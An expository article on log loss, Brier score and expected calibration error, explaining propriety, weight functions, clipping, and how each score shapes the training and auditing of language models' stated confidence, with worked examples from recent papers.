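# Log loss, Brier score and calibration error: what each rewards when it is used to train or audit a model

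## Probability forecasts and the three ways of scoring them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or a computer model assigns to an event before the outcome is known. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain, and statistical models in medicine and finance routinely produce them. Language models can now produce them too, for example by answering a factual question and adding that they are 70% confident. The event is then that the answer is correct. Researchers call this written probability a verbalized confidence. They can also get a confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the possible answers.

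A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, since the forecast allowed for both results. Assessment therefore requires many forecasts and a way to combine their results. The three main measures in machine learning are log loss, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). Developers use these measures to train models and to check them afterwards, so it matters which behaviour each one rewards.

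The forecast is q, the outcome is x (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and the true probability of the event is p. Where the distinction doesn't matter, p also stands for the forecaster's honest belief about that probability.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to each of ten yes-or-no questions, and five turn out yes. The base rate, which is the share of yes outcomes in a set, is then also 0.5. These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that among events given probability q, a share q occurs. But they don't help distinguish the questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no.

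A discriminating forecaster states 0.8 for five of the questions, four of which turn out yes, and 0.2 for the other five, one of which turns out yes. These forecasts are calibrated as well, but they also have resolution, which is how far forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. An overconfident forecaster who sorts the questions into the same two groups but states 0.95 and 0.05 has the same resolution but is no longer calibrated.

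In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared forecast and observed frequencies of rain in a series of 85 forecasts. He warned that a good match between them does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities away from the middle of the scale.

### Three formulas on the same ten forecasts

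A scoring rule is a function that gives one forecast a score once its outcome is known. Log loss and the Brier score are both scoring rules, and for both of them lower is better:

Log loss = −log q if the event happens, −log(1 − q) if it does not

Brier score = (q − x)²

For a set of forecasts one takes the average. ECE works differently. The auditor sorts the forecasts into bins of similar values, compares the mean forecast in each bin with the share of events in it that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

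ECE = Σ (number of forecasts in bin ÷ total number) × |mean forecast in bin − observed frequency in bin|

For the discriminating forecaster the sums are short. Eight of the ten forecasts gave probability 0.8 to what actually happened and two gave it 0.2. With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160. There are two bins, and the observed frequency equals the forecast in both, so the ECE is zero. The same arithmetic for all three forecasters gives:

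| Forecaster | Forecasts | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 ten times | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.8 five times, 0.2 five times | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 five times, 0.05 five times | 0.640 | 0.183 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecaster and the discriminating forecaster tie for the best ECE, and the overconfident forecaster has the worst. The overconfident forecaster beats the base-rate forecaster on log loss and the Brier score because, in this example, it gains more from sorting the questions well than it loses from exaggerating its probabilities.

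A little algebra shows where the Brier figures come from. In a group of questions that all receive the forecast q, and of which a share f turn out yes, the average squared error is (q − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups, with b for the base rate, gives

Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term measures miscalibration, the second measures resolution, and the third depends only on the questions. The discriminating forecaster's Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The overconfident forecaster has the same resolution of 0.09 but a miscalibration term of 0.0225. ECE corresponds only to the first term, but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

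Brier's original example is similar. He scored ten actual forecasts of rain, from a period when it rained on three of the ten occasions, and got 0.19. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. His formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2. On the scale now usual for yes-or-no events, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

### One forecast at a time, or the whole set

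Log loss and the Brier score grade each forecast separately. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call such measures additive: the score for a set is the average of the individual scores, and none of these depends on the other forecasts or their outcomes. ECE is calculated for the set as a whole and is not additive, because the same forecast can lower or raise it depending on the other forecasts in the set.

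Four of the five events in the discriminating forecaster's upper bin happened, which matches the mean forecast of 0.8. If the fifth, also forecast at 0.8, had happened too, the Brier score would have improved from 0.16 to 0.10 and log loss from 0.500 to 0.362. ECE would have worsened from 0 to 0.10, because the bin's mean forecast would have been 0.2 below the observed frequency.

ECE therefore has no natural value for a single response. If we put a lone forecast in its own bin, the formula reduces to the absolute error, |q − x|. Absolute error rewards quite different behaviour from the Brier score, even though the two formulas differ only by the square.

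### Proper scoring rules

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would try to improve their scores by "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of trying to predict the weather. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. If the event has probability p and the report is q, the expected score is

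p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first, (q − p)², is zero only at q = p. This first term is the regret, which is how much reporting q instead of the true probability p raises the expected score. Expected log loss, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is also lowest only at q = p, because it is a convex function of q whose slope is zero only there.

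Now take the absolute error. The expected score is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

This expected error is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end unless p = 0.5, where the line is flat. The best report is therefore 1 for any p above 0.5 and 0 for any p below it. With p = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson show the same result for what they call the linear score, where a forecaster always does best by moving the forecast to 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the same two reports have expected scores of 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest report is better.

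The absolute error still turns up in proposals for training language models. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) studied whether teaching a model to agree with users who are wrong also damages its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, by rewarding agreement with planted wrong answers. Its ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). In an appendix, Sahoo suggests adding the term −|p̂ − 1[correct]| to the reward as a remedy, where p̂ is the model's probability for the option it selects and 1[correct] is 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. Sahoo says this discourages inflated confidence because the term is largest when confidence matches correctness.

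That is true after the fact, but the model has to state its confidence beforehand. The untrained model got 55.6% of the questions right. If it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, honestly stating 0.556 each time would give an average penalty of 0.494, while stating complete certainty would give 0.444. The term would therefore reward certainty, and the resulting ECE would be 0.444, more than four times what Sahoo measured. When the chance of being right is below one half, the same term rewards the lowest confidence the model can express. Sahoo did not train a model with this penalty, and other parts of the reward might counteract this incentive, but its direction is clear. Squaring the difference would remove the problem.

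Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the quadratic score, I. J. Good with the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, published as a journal article in 2007, then gave a general characterization in which proper rules correspond to convex functions. Because there are infinitely many convex functions, propriety narrows the choice of score but does not determine it. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximize, whereas most later work reverses the sign and treats them as penalties.

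### Training target and audit target

A score can serve as a training target, which developers optimize a model for, or as an audit target, which they or others use to judge the model afterwards. The two targets are often different scores for the same model.

In supervised training, the score serves as the loss. The developer computes the average score of the model's forecasts on examples with known outcomes, then adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower that average. With a strictly proper rule, enough data and a flexible enough model, the average is lowest when the model forecasts the true probability for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel note that choosing log loss here gives maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting probability models. Language models learn to predict the next word fragment by minimizing the same loss.

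Reinforcement learning turns the score into a reward by changing its sign. The model writes a whole response, including its stated confidence, a program grades the response, and training makes highly rewarded responses more frequent. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several responses to the same prompt. Because the model samples its confidence as text, training cannot adjust the number directly and can only favour some statements over others. On any one correct answer, a claim of 100% earns more than a claim of 70%, even if 70% is the honest figure. The honest figure earns more only on average, across correct and wrong answers.

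Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score for both training and auditing. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. At 70% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49. They also trained the same base model on correctness alone, and audited both models with several measures, including the Brier score and a ten-bin ECE, which was not used in training.

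On HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained on correctness alone answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would get the same scores, because both measures would then equal its error rate. The model trained with the Brier term had nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%, but a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.03.

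The improvement is large, but a well-chosen constant could have delivered most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% on every question would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. The smaller, remaining part of the fall reflects an ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which ECE alone could not have shown.

The choice among proper rules also matters when one is used as the training target. All proper rules have their optimum at the true probabilities, but no trained model reaches it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that they affect training differently when data are finite. Log loss and the Brier score both reward the honest report most, but they penalize departures from it differently because they give different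 weights to errors at different probability levels.

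## How log loss and Brier score price the same error differently

Real forecasters are often wrong, and strictly proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize the same error. The regret measures the penalty for each error.

For the Brier score, as shown earlier, it is (q − p)². For log loss, it is the expected loss at q minus the expected loss at p:

[−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)] − [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

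= p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Suppose one forecaster reports 0.001 for events with a true probability of 0.01, and another reports 0.4 for events with a true probability of 0.5.

| True probability | Report | Brier regret | Log regret |
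|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0204 |

Reporting 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5 raises the expected Brier score about 123 times as much as reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01. It raises the expected log loss only about 1.5 times as much. The Brier increase depends on the distance between the reported and true probabilities, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.009 in the second, while the log loss increase depends on their ratios, and 0.001 is too low by a factor of ten.

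The direction of the error also matters under log loss. If the true probability is 0.001 and the forecaster says 0.01, rather than the reverse, the Brier regret is still 0.000081, but the log regret falls from 0.0141 to 0.0067. For this pair of probabilities, understating the risk produces about twice as much log regret as overstating it.

### Scores as sums of yes-or-no decisions

The difference is easier to judge if we look at how people use forecasts. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Compared with the other choice, taking it on a dry day makes her 2 units worse off, and leaving it at home on a wet day makes her 3 units worse off. If the probability of rain is p, she should take the umbrella when 3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.4.

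Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.5 and Alice relies on a forecast of 0.35. She leaves her umbrella at home, with an expected cost of 1.5 units, when taking it would have had an expected cost of 1. A forecast of 0.45, or even 0.95, would have done no harm, because she would have correctly taken the umbrella.

Every decision of this kind has a threshold c, equal to the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two costs. A wrong forecast does harm only if it and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of c. The expected harm is then |p − c| times the sum of the costs, which for Alice is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

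Someone who publishes a forecast rarely knows which decisions it will serve. One answer is to add up the harm over all possible thresholds, with a weight function w(c) to say how much each threshold counts:

Regret = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, over all c between p and q

Essentially every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events has this form. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen's *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005) interprets each rule as a mixture of yes-or-no decisions with different penalties for errors. It credits the most general version of the underlying theorem to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), and earlier versions to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971).

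The slope of a smooth rule's expected score with respect to q always equals (q − p)w(q), so dividing the slope by q − p gives the weight function w(q).

Brier score: slope = 2(q − p), so w(q) = 2

Log loss: slope = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q))

Buja and colleagues list the Brier weight as 1, which gives half the squared error. Multiplying a rule by a constant does not change how it ranks forecasts, so only the shape of the weight function matters.

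For the Brier score that shape is flat, which exactly fits a bet Levinstein describes. A ticket pays $2 if an event happens, and its price is a random amount between $0 and $2. A forecaster who says 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5 will wrongly refuse the ticket at prices between $0.80 and $1.00. The price falls in that range one time in ten, and refusing then forgoes 10 cents on average. The mistake therefore costs an average of $0.01 per bet, which matches the Brier regret of 0.01.

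For log loss, the weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. A low threshold means that a precaution costs little compared with the damage it would prevent. If the true risk is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001, the user will skip every precaution that costs between a thousandth and a hundredth of the damage, even though all of them are worth taking. Log loss gives thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 a total weight of 2.31, compared with 0.41 for those between 0.4 and 0.5. The Brier score gives the same two ranges totals of 0.018 and 0.2. Choosing between the two rules therefore means judging how much different decisions matter.

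For small errors, the integral is approximately ½w(p)(q − p)². The weight for log loss is about 25 times larger at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, so a small error at p = 0.01 increases expected log loss about as much as an error five times larger at p = 0.5.

### The beta family

Log loss and the Brier score belong to a larger family that Buja and colleagues define by the weight function

w(q) = q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1)

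The beta family is named after the probability distribution with the same formula. When α and β are equal, the rule is symmetric around 0.5, and their shared value controls how much weight lies near 0 and 1.

| α = β | Rule | Weight at 0.01 relative to weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | Boosting loss | 127 |
| 0 | Log loss | 25 |
| ½ | Halfway between log loss and Brier | 5 |
| 1 | Brier score | 1 |
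| 2 | Between Brier and error counting | 0.04 |
| → ∞ | Misclassification rate | 0 |

Boosting loss, which comes from a method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one, puts even more weight on extreme probabilities than log loss does. The misclassification rate, at the other end of the family, only counts how often the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5. All its weight is on that one threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.51 scores as well as one of 0.7.

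Unequal values of α and β move the weight to one side. If both grow while α/(α + β) stays fixed at some value c, the weight concentrates around c, and the rule approaches the loss for a single decision made at that threshold. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring. A hospital that orders a test whenever the risk of a disease exceeds 5% could tailor its loss function to a threshold of 0.05.

### Two forecasters in opposite order

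Since the weights differ, the two rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose two forecasters answer 2,000 questions. Half concern rare events with a true probability of 0.01, and ten of these 1,000 events happen. The other half concern events with a true probability of 0.5, and 500 happen. Forecaster A says 0.0001 for each rare event and 0.5 for each of the others. Forecaster B says 0.01 for each rare event and 0.4 for each of the others.

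| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.0001 and 0.5) | 0.1300 | 0.3927 |
| B (0.01 and 0.4) | 0.1350 | 0.3848 |

A has the better Brier score and B has the better log loss. Both are wrong on exactly half the questions, so there are no grounds for calling either more honest or careful overall. A is the better adviser for someone placing bets at roughly even odds. B is better for someone deciding on cheap precautions against rare disasters, because someone following A's forecasts would reject every precaution that costs more than a ten-thousandth of the damage.

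With one bin for each forecast value, expected calibration error (ECE) is lower for A (0.005) than for B (0.05). This is because ECE measures absolute gaps, and a gap of 0.0099 counts as small wherever it occurs.

B's lead on log loss depends on very few outcomes. If six of the rare events had happened instead of ten, with everything else the same, A would have had the lower log loss as well. A scoring rule that weights extreme probabilities heavily is sensitive to errors there, but a few unexpected outcomes can then decide a comparison across thousands of forecasts.

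### Unbounded penalties and clipping

The Brier score of a single forecast is at most 1, but log loss grows without bound as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. If a forecaster says 0 for an event with a true probability of 0.01, the Brier regret is 0.0001, while the log regret is infinite. A single event that happens after a forecast of 0 also makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

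Buja and colleagues trace this to the weight function. The penalty for missing an event is unbounded when the total weight on thresholds near zero is infinite, as it is for 1/(q(1 − q)).

One argument for the infinite penalty is that a person who really gives an event no chance would accept any bet against it, at any stakes, and could lose everything. But a forecaster may also say 0 by mistake or because of rounding. A language model that writes its confidence in whole percentages can't express a probability between 0 and 1%, so an infinite penalty for "0%" would be partly due to the format.

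Developers usually avoid the problem by clipping, or replacing very low and very high probabilities with fixed limits before computing the score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model separately with five proper scoring rules and clipped all probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. Their log-score reward therefore could not fall below about −6.9, so they could set a penalty of −8 for answers without a readable probability and be sure that any valid forecast would score higher. No finite penalty could have guaranteed this without clipping.

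Clipping changes the scoring rule. In effect, it sets the weight function to zero below 0.001 and above 0.999, so decisions with thresholds in those ranges no longer count. The clipped rule is still proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because other reports can tie with it. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of one in a million gets the same score for reporting that probability as for reporting one in a thousand.

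The floor also weakens the penalty for overconfident low forecasts, as Turtel and colleagues note. A forecast of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.01 has a log regret of 0.0362, but clipping the forecast to 0.001 reduces the regret to 0.0141. Clipping lowers A's average log loss from 0.3927 to 0.3816, which is below B's 0.3848 and reverses their ranking. An auditor who reports a log loss should therefore state the clipping limits, because they can determine which model scores better. Clipping at 0.001 hardly changes the Brier score, since at most it lowers the penalty for a single forecast from 1 to 0.998.

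### Locality and next-token training

Despite these problems, log loss is the standard loss for training language models. One reason is that it is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier score can also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other outcomes. This difference arises only with three or more outcomes, because with two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Suppose there are three outcomes and a forecaster gives 0.5 to the one that occurs. The log loss is 0.693 however the remaining 0.5 is divided. The Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.5 if the remainder all went to one wrong outcome and 0.375 if it was split evenly between the two.

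*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites José Bernardo's 1979 theorem that every proper, local scoring rule is equivalent to log loss. Locality matters greatly for text, because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) can produce more than 10^450 different texts of 100 tokens. A Brier score for the whole text would require summing the squared probabilities of all of them, while log loss requires only the probability of the one text in the training data.

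That probability is also easy to compute. A language model predicts each token given those before it, and the probability of the text is the product of these predictions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(text) = −log p(first token) − log p(second token, given the first) − …

Adding up the log loss token by token therefore gives exactly the log loss of the whole text.

Log loss also gives a better training signal. For a yes-or-no event, a model typically computes an unrestricted number, the logit, and converts it to a probability q with the logistic function. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the slope of log loss with respect to the logit is q − x, and the slope of the Brier score is 2(q − x)q(1 − q). If the event happens after a forecast of 0.001, the slopes are about −0.999 and −0.002, so training on the Brier score does very little, at first,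 to correct a confident mistake. Buja and colleagues show that log loss is convex in the logit, while the Brier score is not. For a linear model, this means log loss has no false minima and no flat regions far from the optimum.

### Brier-type scores for text

Shao and colleagues avoid the problem of size by calculating a Brier score at each position, where the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and adding up the scores. The sum is still strictly proper, because a model that predicts every token with the right probability also gives every text the right probability. But unlike the sum of log losses, it does not equal the score for the whole text, so it is a new scoring rule.

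They trained translation and summarization models with this loss and with the spherical score, another bounded proper rule. They report that changing the loss alone substantially improved the quality of generated text. They also report gains for two larger open language models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, but they used the new losses on these only for instruction tuning, a short later stage of training with 52,000 examples. The models' original training had used log loss, so the result does not show that the Brier score could replace it there. Better translations or summaries are also little evidence that the probabilities are right.

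The difference in weights matters for label smoothing, which developers often use to prevent overconfidence by training the model to keep a little probability on every token. Shao and colleagues consider 100 possible labels, with a target of 0.901 for the correct label and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that instead puts all its probability on the correct label gets an expected log score of minus infinity. Its expected Brier score, which they write as a reward so that higher is better, is 0.8020, when the best possible is 0.8119. Its expected spherical score is 0.9010, when the best possible is 0.9011. Because these differences are so small, models trained with the Brier and spherical scores tended not to learn the smoothing. Shao and colleagues therefore added a logarithmic penalty for any label whose probability falls below the target minimum, which restores the extreme weights of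 log loss only where they were needed.

The Brier score has a further use for models that do not provide probabilities at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, built a system that generates several tokens at once by producing a continuous vector, and then decodes the vector into text. One can draw samples from such a model but not read off the probability of a given text. For m possible outcomes, they write the Brier score as a reward:

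2 × (probability of the actual outcome) − (sum of all squared probabilities)

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical, so two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that matches the real text and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. Log loss has no unbiased estimate from a fixed number of samples, because the logarithm is not a polynomial in the probability.

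They combined such estimates for sequences of one to four tokens into a measure called BrierLM. On conventional models, where both measures are available, BrierLM and log loss had a correlation of −0.966 across models and stages of training. The correlation is negative because better models have a higher BrierLM and a lower log loss. Close agreement is expected when models differ mainly in overall quality, but the measures could still disagree about two good models with different kinds of error. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) extends squared scoring to another kind of model that generates text through continuous vectors.

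### If the optimum is the same, does the choice matter?

A model that reaches the true probabilities has zero regret under every strictly proper rule, whatever the rule's weight function. If a developer's model can reach them, the developer could choose whichever of these rules is easiest to optimize.

This is correct if the model can reach the optimum, and in some settings it nearly can. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) discusses an algorithm called pool adjacent violators, which converts raw scores into probabilities using a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. On the data used to fit it, the curve is optimal for every proper scoring rule at once. It is flexible enough that improving accuracy at one threshold does not have to reduce accuracy at another.

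Their main experiment used a much less flexible method. A speaker recognition system produces a raw score for how well a recording matches a known voice. To convert this score into a measure of the strength of the evidence, they could only multiply it by one number and add another. They chose the two numbers by minimizing log loss, the Brier score or an asymmetric rule from the beta family on about 120 million scores. They then tested the results on about 80 million trials, using a cost measure with two thresholds, which required the evidence to favour a match by roughly 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1.

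The Brier score and the asymmetric rule did better than log loss on this measure, even though log loss has more weight at the extremes. Brümmer and Doddington also trained with an artificially low prior probability of a match, so strong evidence for a match led to a probability near the middle of the scale, where the Brier score has relatively more of its weight. Log loss spread its weight more widely, and its fit was better at lower thresholds but worse at the two that counted. Boosting loss, which has even more weight at the extremes, did very poorly.

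A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since there were 120 million scores. The two-number conversion could not fit well everywhere, so the rule determined where it did. When Brümmer and Doddington fitted the flexible curve on the same training data, it performed about as well on the test as the two-number conversion did under the best proper rule. They caution that their ranking might not hold for other recognizers, other thresholds or small data sets.

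Buja and colleagues show the same effect with an artificial example from David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti. Each of 4,000 cases has two measurements, and the true probability rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square. The boundaries where the true probability equals 0.3 and 0.5 are both straight lines, but they are not parallel. A linear logistic model's boundaries are always parallel, so they cannot match both. Fitting the model with log loss gives a compromise close to the direction of the true 0.5 line, which makes its 0.3 line wrong. Fitting the same model with a rule whose weight is concentrated around 0.3 reproduces the true 0.3 line almost exactly.

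The gain was smaller on real medical data. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes in 724 patients and compared ordinary log loss with a rule tailored to high probabilities, using repeated random splits of the data. The tailored rule significantly reduced the loss from decisions made at a threshold of 0.95, but its advantage at 0.90 was borderline, and it did slightly worse at 0.5.

Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help less as a model becomes more flexible, and large language models are far more flexible than linear models. But a flexible model can still stop short of the optimum because it has too little data or training ends early. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same data for the same number of steps with each of five strictly proper scoring rules, and the resulting forecasters differed.

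Brümmer and Doddington point out that log loss spreads its weight over a wide range of thresholds, which helps prevent overfitting, and that rules with a narrower focus may make overfitting worse in complex models. A developer who only cares about thresholds near 0.5 might therefore still do better by training on log loss and auditing with a rule focused on those thresholds.

### Practical stakes and epistemic risk

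Philosophers have faced the same choice in epistemic utility theory, which uses scoring rules to measure how accurate a person's beliefs are. Its defenders try to justify rules of rational belief by showing that people who break them are needlessly inaccurate. Levinstein explains that these arguments depend on a proper scoring rule, but that accuracy alone does not seem to single out the proper rules, let alone a particular one.

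Levinstein distinguishes objectivists from subjectivists. Objectivists hold that a single rule, usually the Brier score, is correct for everyone. Subjectivists hold that the rule expresses a person's own epistemic values, as a utility function expresses practical preferences. He lists Richard Pettigrew among the objectivists and reads James Joyce as leaning towards subjectivism.

On the subjectivist view, one can read the weight function as an attitude to epistemic risk. A forecast close to 0 or 1 is a gamble, because it will score either very well or very badly. The amount at stake is the difference between the scores for the two possible outcomes. The formulas of Buja and colleagues imply that this difference grows at the rate w(q) as the forecast q rises above 0.5. Under the Brier score, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 puts 0.8 at stake, and moving on to 0.99 adds only 0.18. Under log loss, the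 first move puts 2.20 at stake and the second adds another 2.40. Adopting log loss thus means treating the step from 90% to 99% as a bigger commitment than the step from 50% to 90%. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them affects how heavily a mistaken belief is penalized but not what an honest person should report.

Levinstein takes the weight at a threshold to be the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is expected to be at stake in it. If a person considers every threshold possible, the weight is positive everywhere, so their rule is strictly proper. This justifies propriety without assuming that accuracy is valuable in itself, but it does assume that people maximize expected utility, that their beliefs do not influence the events being predicted, and that they attach no value to holding a belief for its own sake.

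On this account, there is no reason to expect one rule to suit all questions. Few decisions about rain depend on whether its probability is above or below 5%, so Levinstein suggests a rule with most of its weight in the middle, such as the spherical score. For the risk that his house will burn down, the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 affects how much he should pay for insurance, so log loss is a better fit. But whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten million makes no difference to anything he would do, and log loss still gives the thresholds between those two figures almost exactly the same total weight as those between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A log loss clipped at a suitably low probability would come closer to what he describes. The clipping limit would then mark the probability below which no decision is expected to depend on the forecast.

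Levinstein's overall score for a person's beliefs adds up a score for each proposition, each with its own scoring rule and weight. Whether it will rain gets more weight than whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because people are much more likely to act on their beliefs about rain. A developer who applies one rule with equal weight to every question in a training set assumes that all the questions matter equally and that the same rule suits them all.

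## What models learn when only the proper scoring rule is changed

Turtel and colleagues showed how much the choice among strictly proper rules can matter for a large language model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the same forecasting questions with five different rewards and kept all other settings fixed.

The questions concern news events from July 2024 to January 2026. One asks whether André Ventura will win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. The model receives each question with summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date. It reasons in writing, then gives a probability for an event 7 to 90 days ahead. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The outcome was yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions.

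Turtel and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO that compares eight responses to each question but does not rescale rewards within a group, since that could distort the scoring rule's incentives. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so the model saw at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set. A run this short is unlikely to reach the optimum, so the choice of scoring rule could affect what the model learns.

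### Five rewards and their results

The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8), with α = 2 and β = 8, has most of its weight at low probabilities and peaks at 0.125, while Beta(8,8) has most of its weight around 0.5.

Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts at 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps the rules proper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that a log score is not proper if it only puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.9995 does better on average by claiming 1, because the claim scores slightly better if the event happens and the same if it doesn't. Clipping at both ends removes this advantage because it scores both claims as 0.999.

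The table gives the results for five responses to each test question, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a random question whose outcome was yes received a higher forecast than a random question whose outcome was no. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, and guessing gives 0.5. The token count is the average length of a response.

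| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

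Training on any of the five rules lowered the Brier score. The Brier reward lowered it by 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314, and the log reward lowered it by 0.0207. The scores of these two models differ by 0.0005, about a fortieth of the improvement either made in training. The Beta(8,8) reward lowered the score by 0.0130, but the 99% confidence interval for that reduction includes zero.

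Turtel and colleagues scored every model with all five rules. Only the log-trained and Brier-trained models had the best score on the rule used to train them. The Brier-trained model also had the best spherical score, and the log-trained model also had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models, so its weak results on the other measures do not come from successfully trading accuracy elsewhere for accuracy near 0.5.

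A more likely reason is that this reward gives the model little to learn from on these questions. Most of the events did not happen, so many good forecasts are low, and Beta(8,8) has less than a thousandth as much weight at 0.1 as at 0.5. If an event does not happen, lowering the forecast from 0.20 to 0.05 improves the Brier reward by 0.0375, but it improves the Beta(8,8) reward, whose worst possible penalty is 0.5, by only about 0.0007. Responses with quite different forecasts then get almost the same reward, so a method that compares responses can barely distinguish them.

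The Beta(8,8) model also wrote the longest responses, more than seven times as long as those of the model trained on the spherical score. Turtel and colleagues do not explain this variation in length, but they point out that it means the five models did not receive the same amount of computation, despite equal numbers of steps and responses.

### Bias, information and noise

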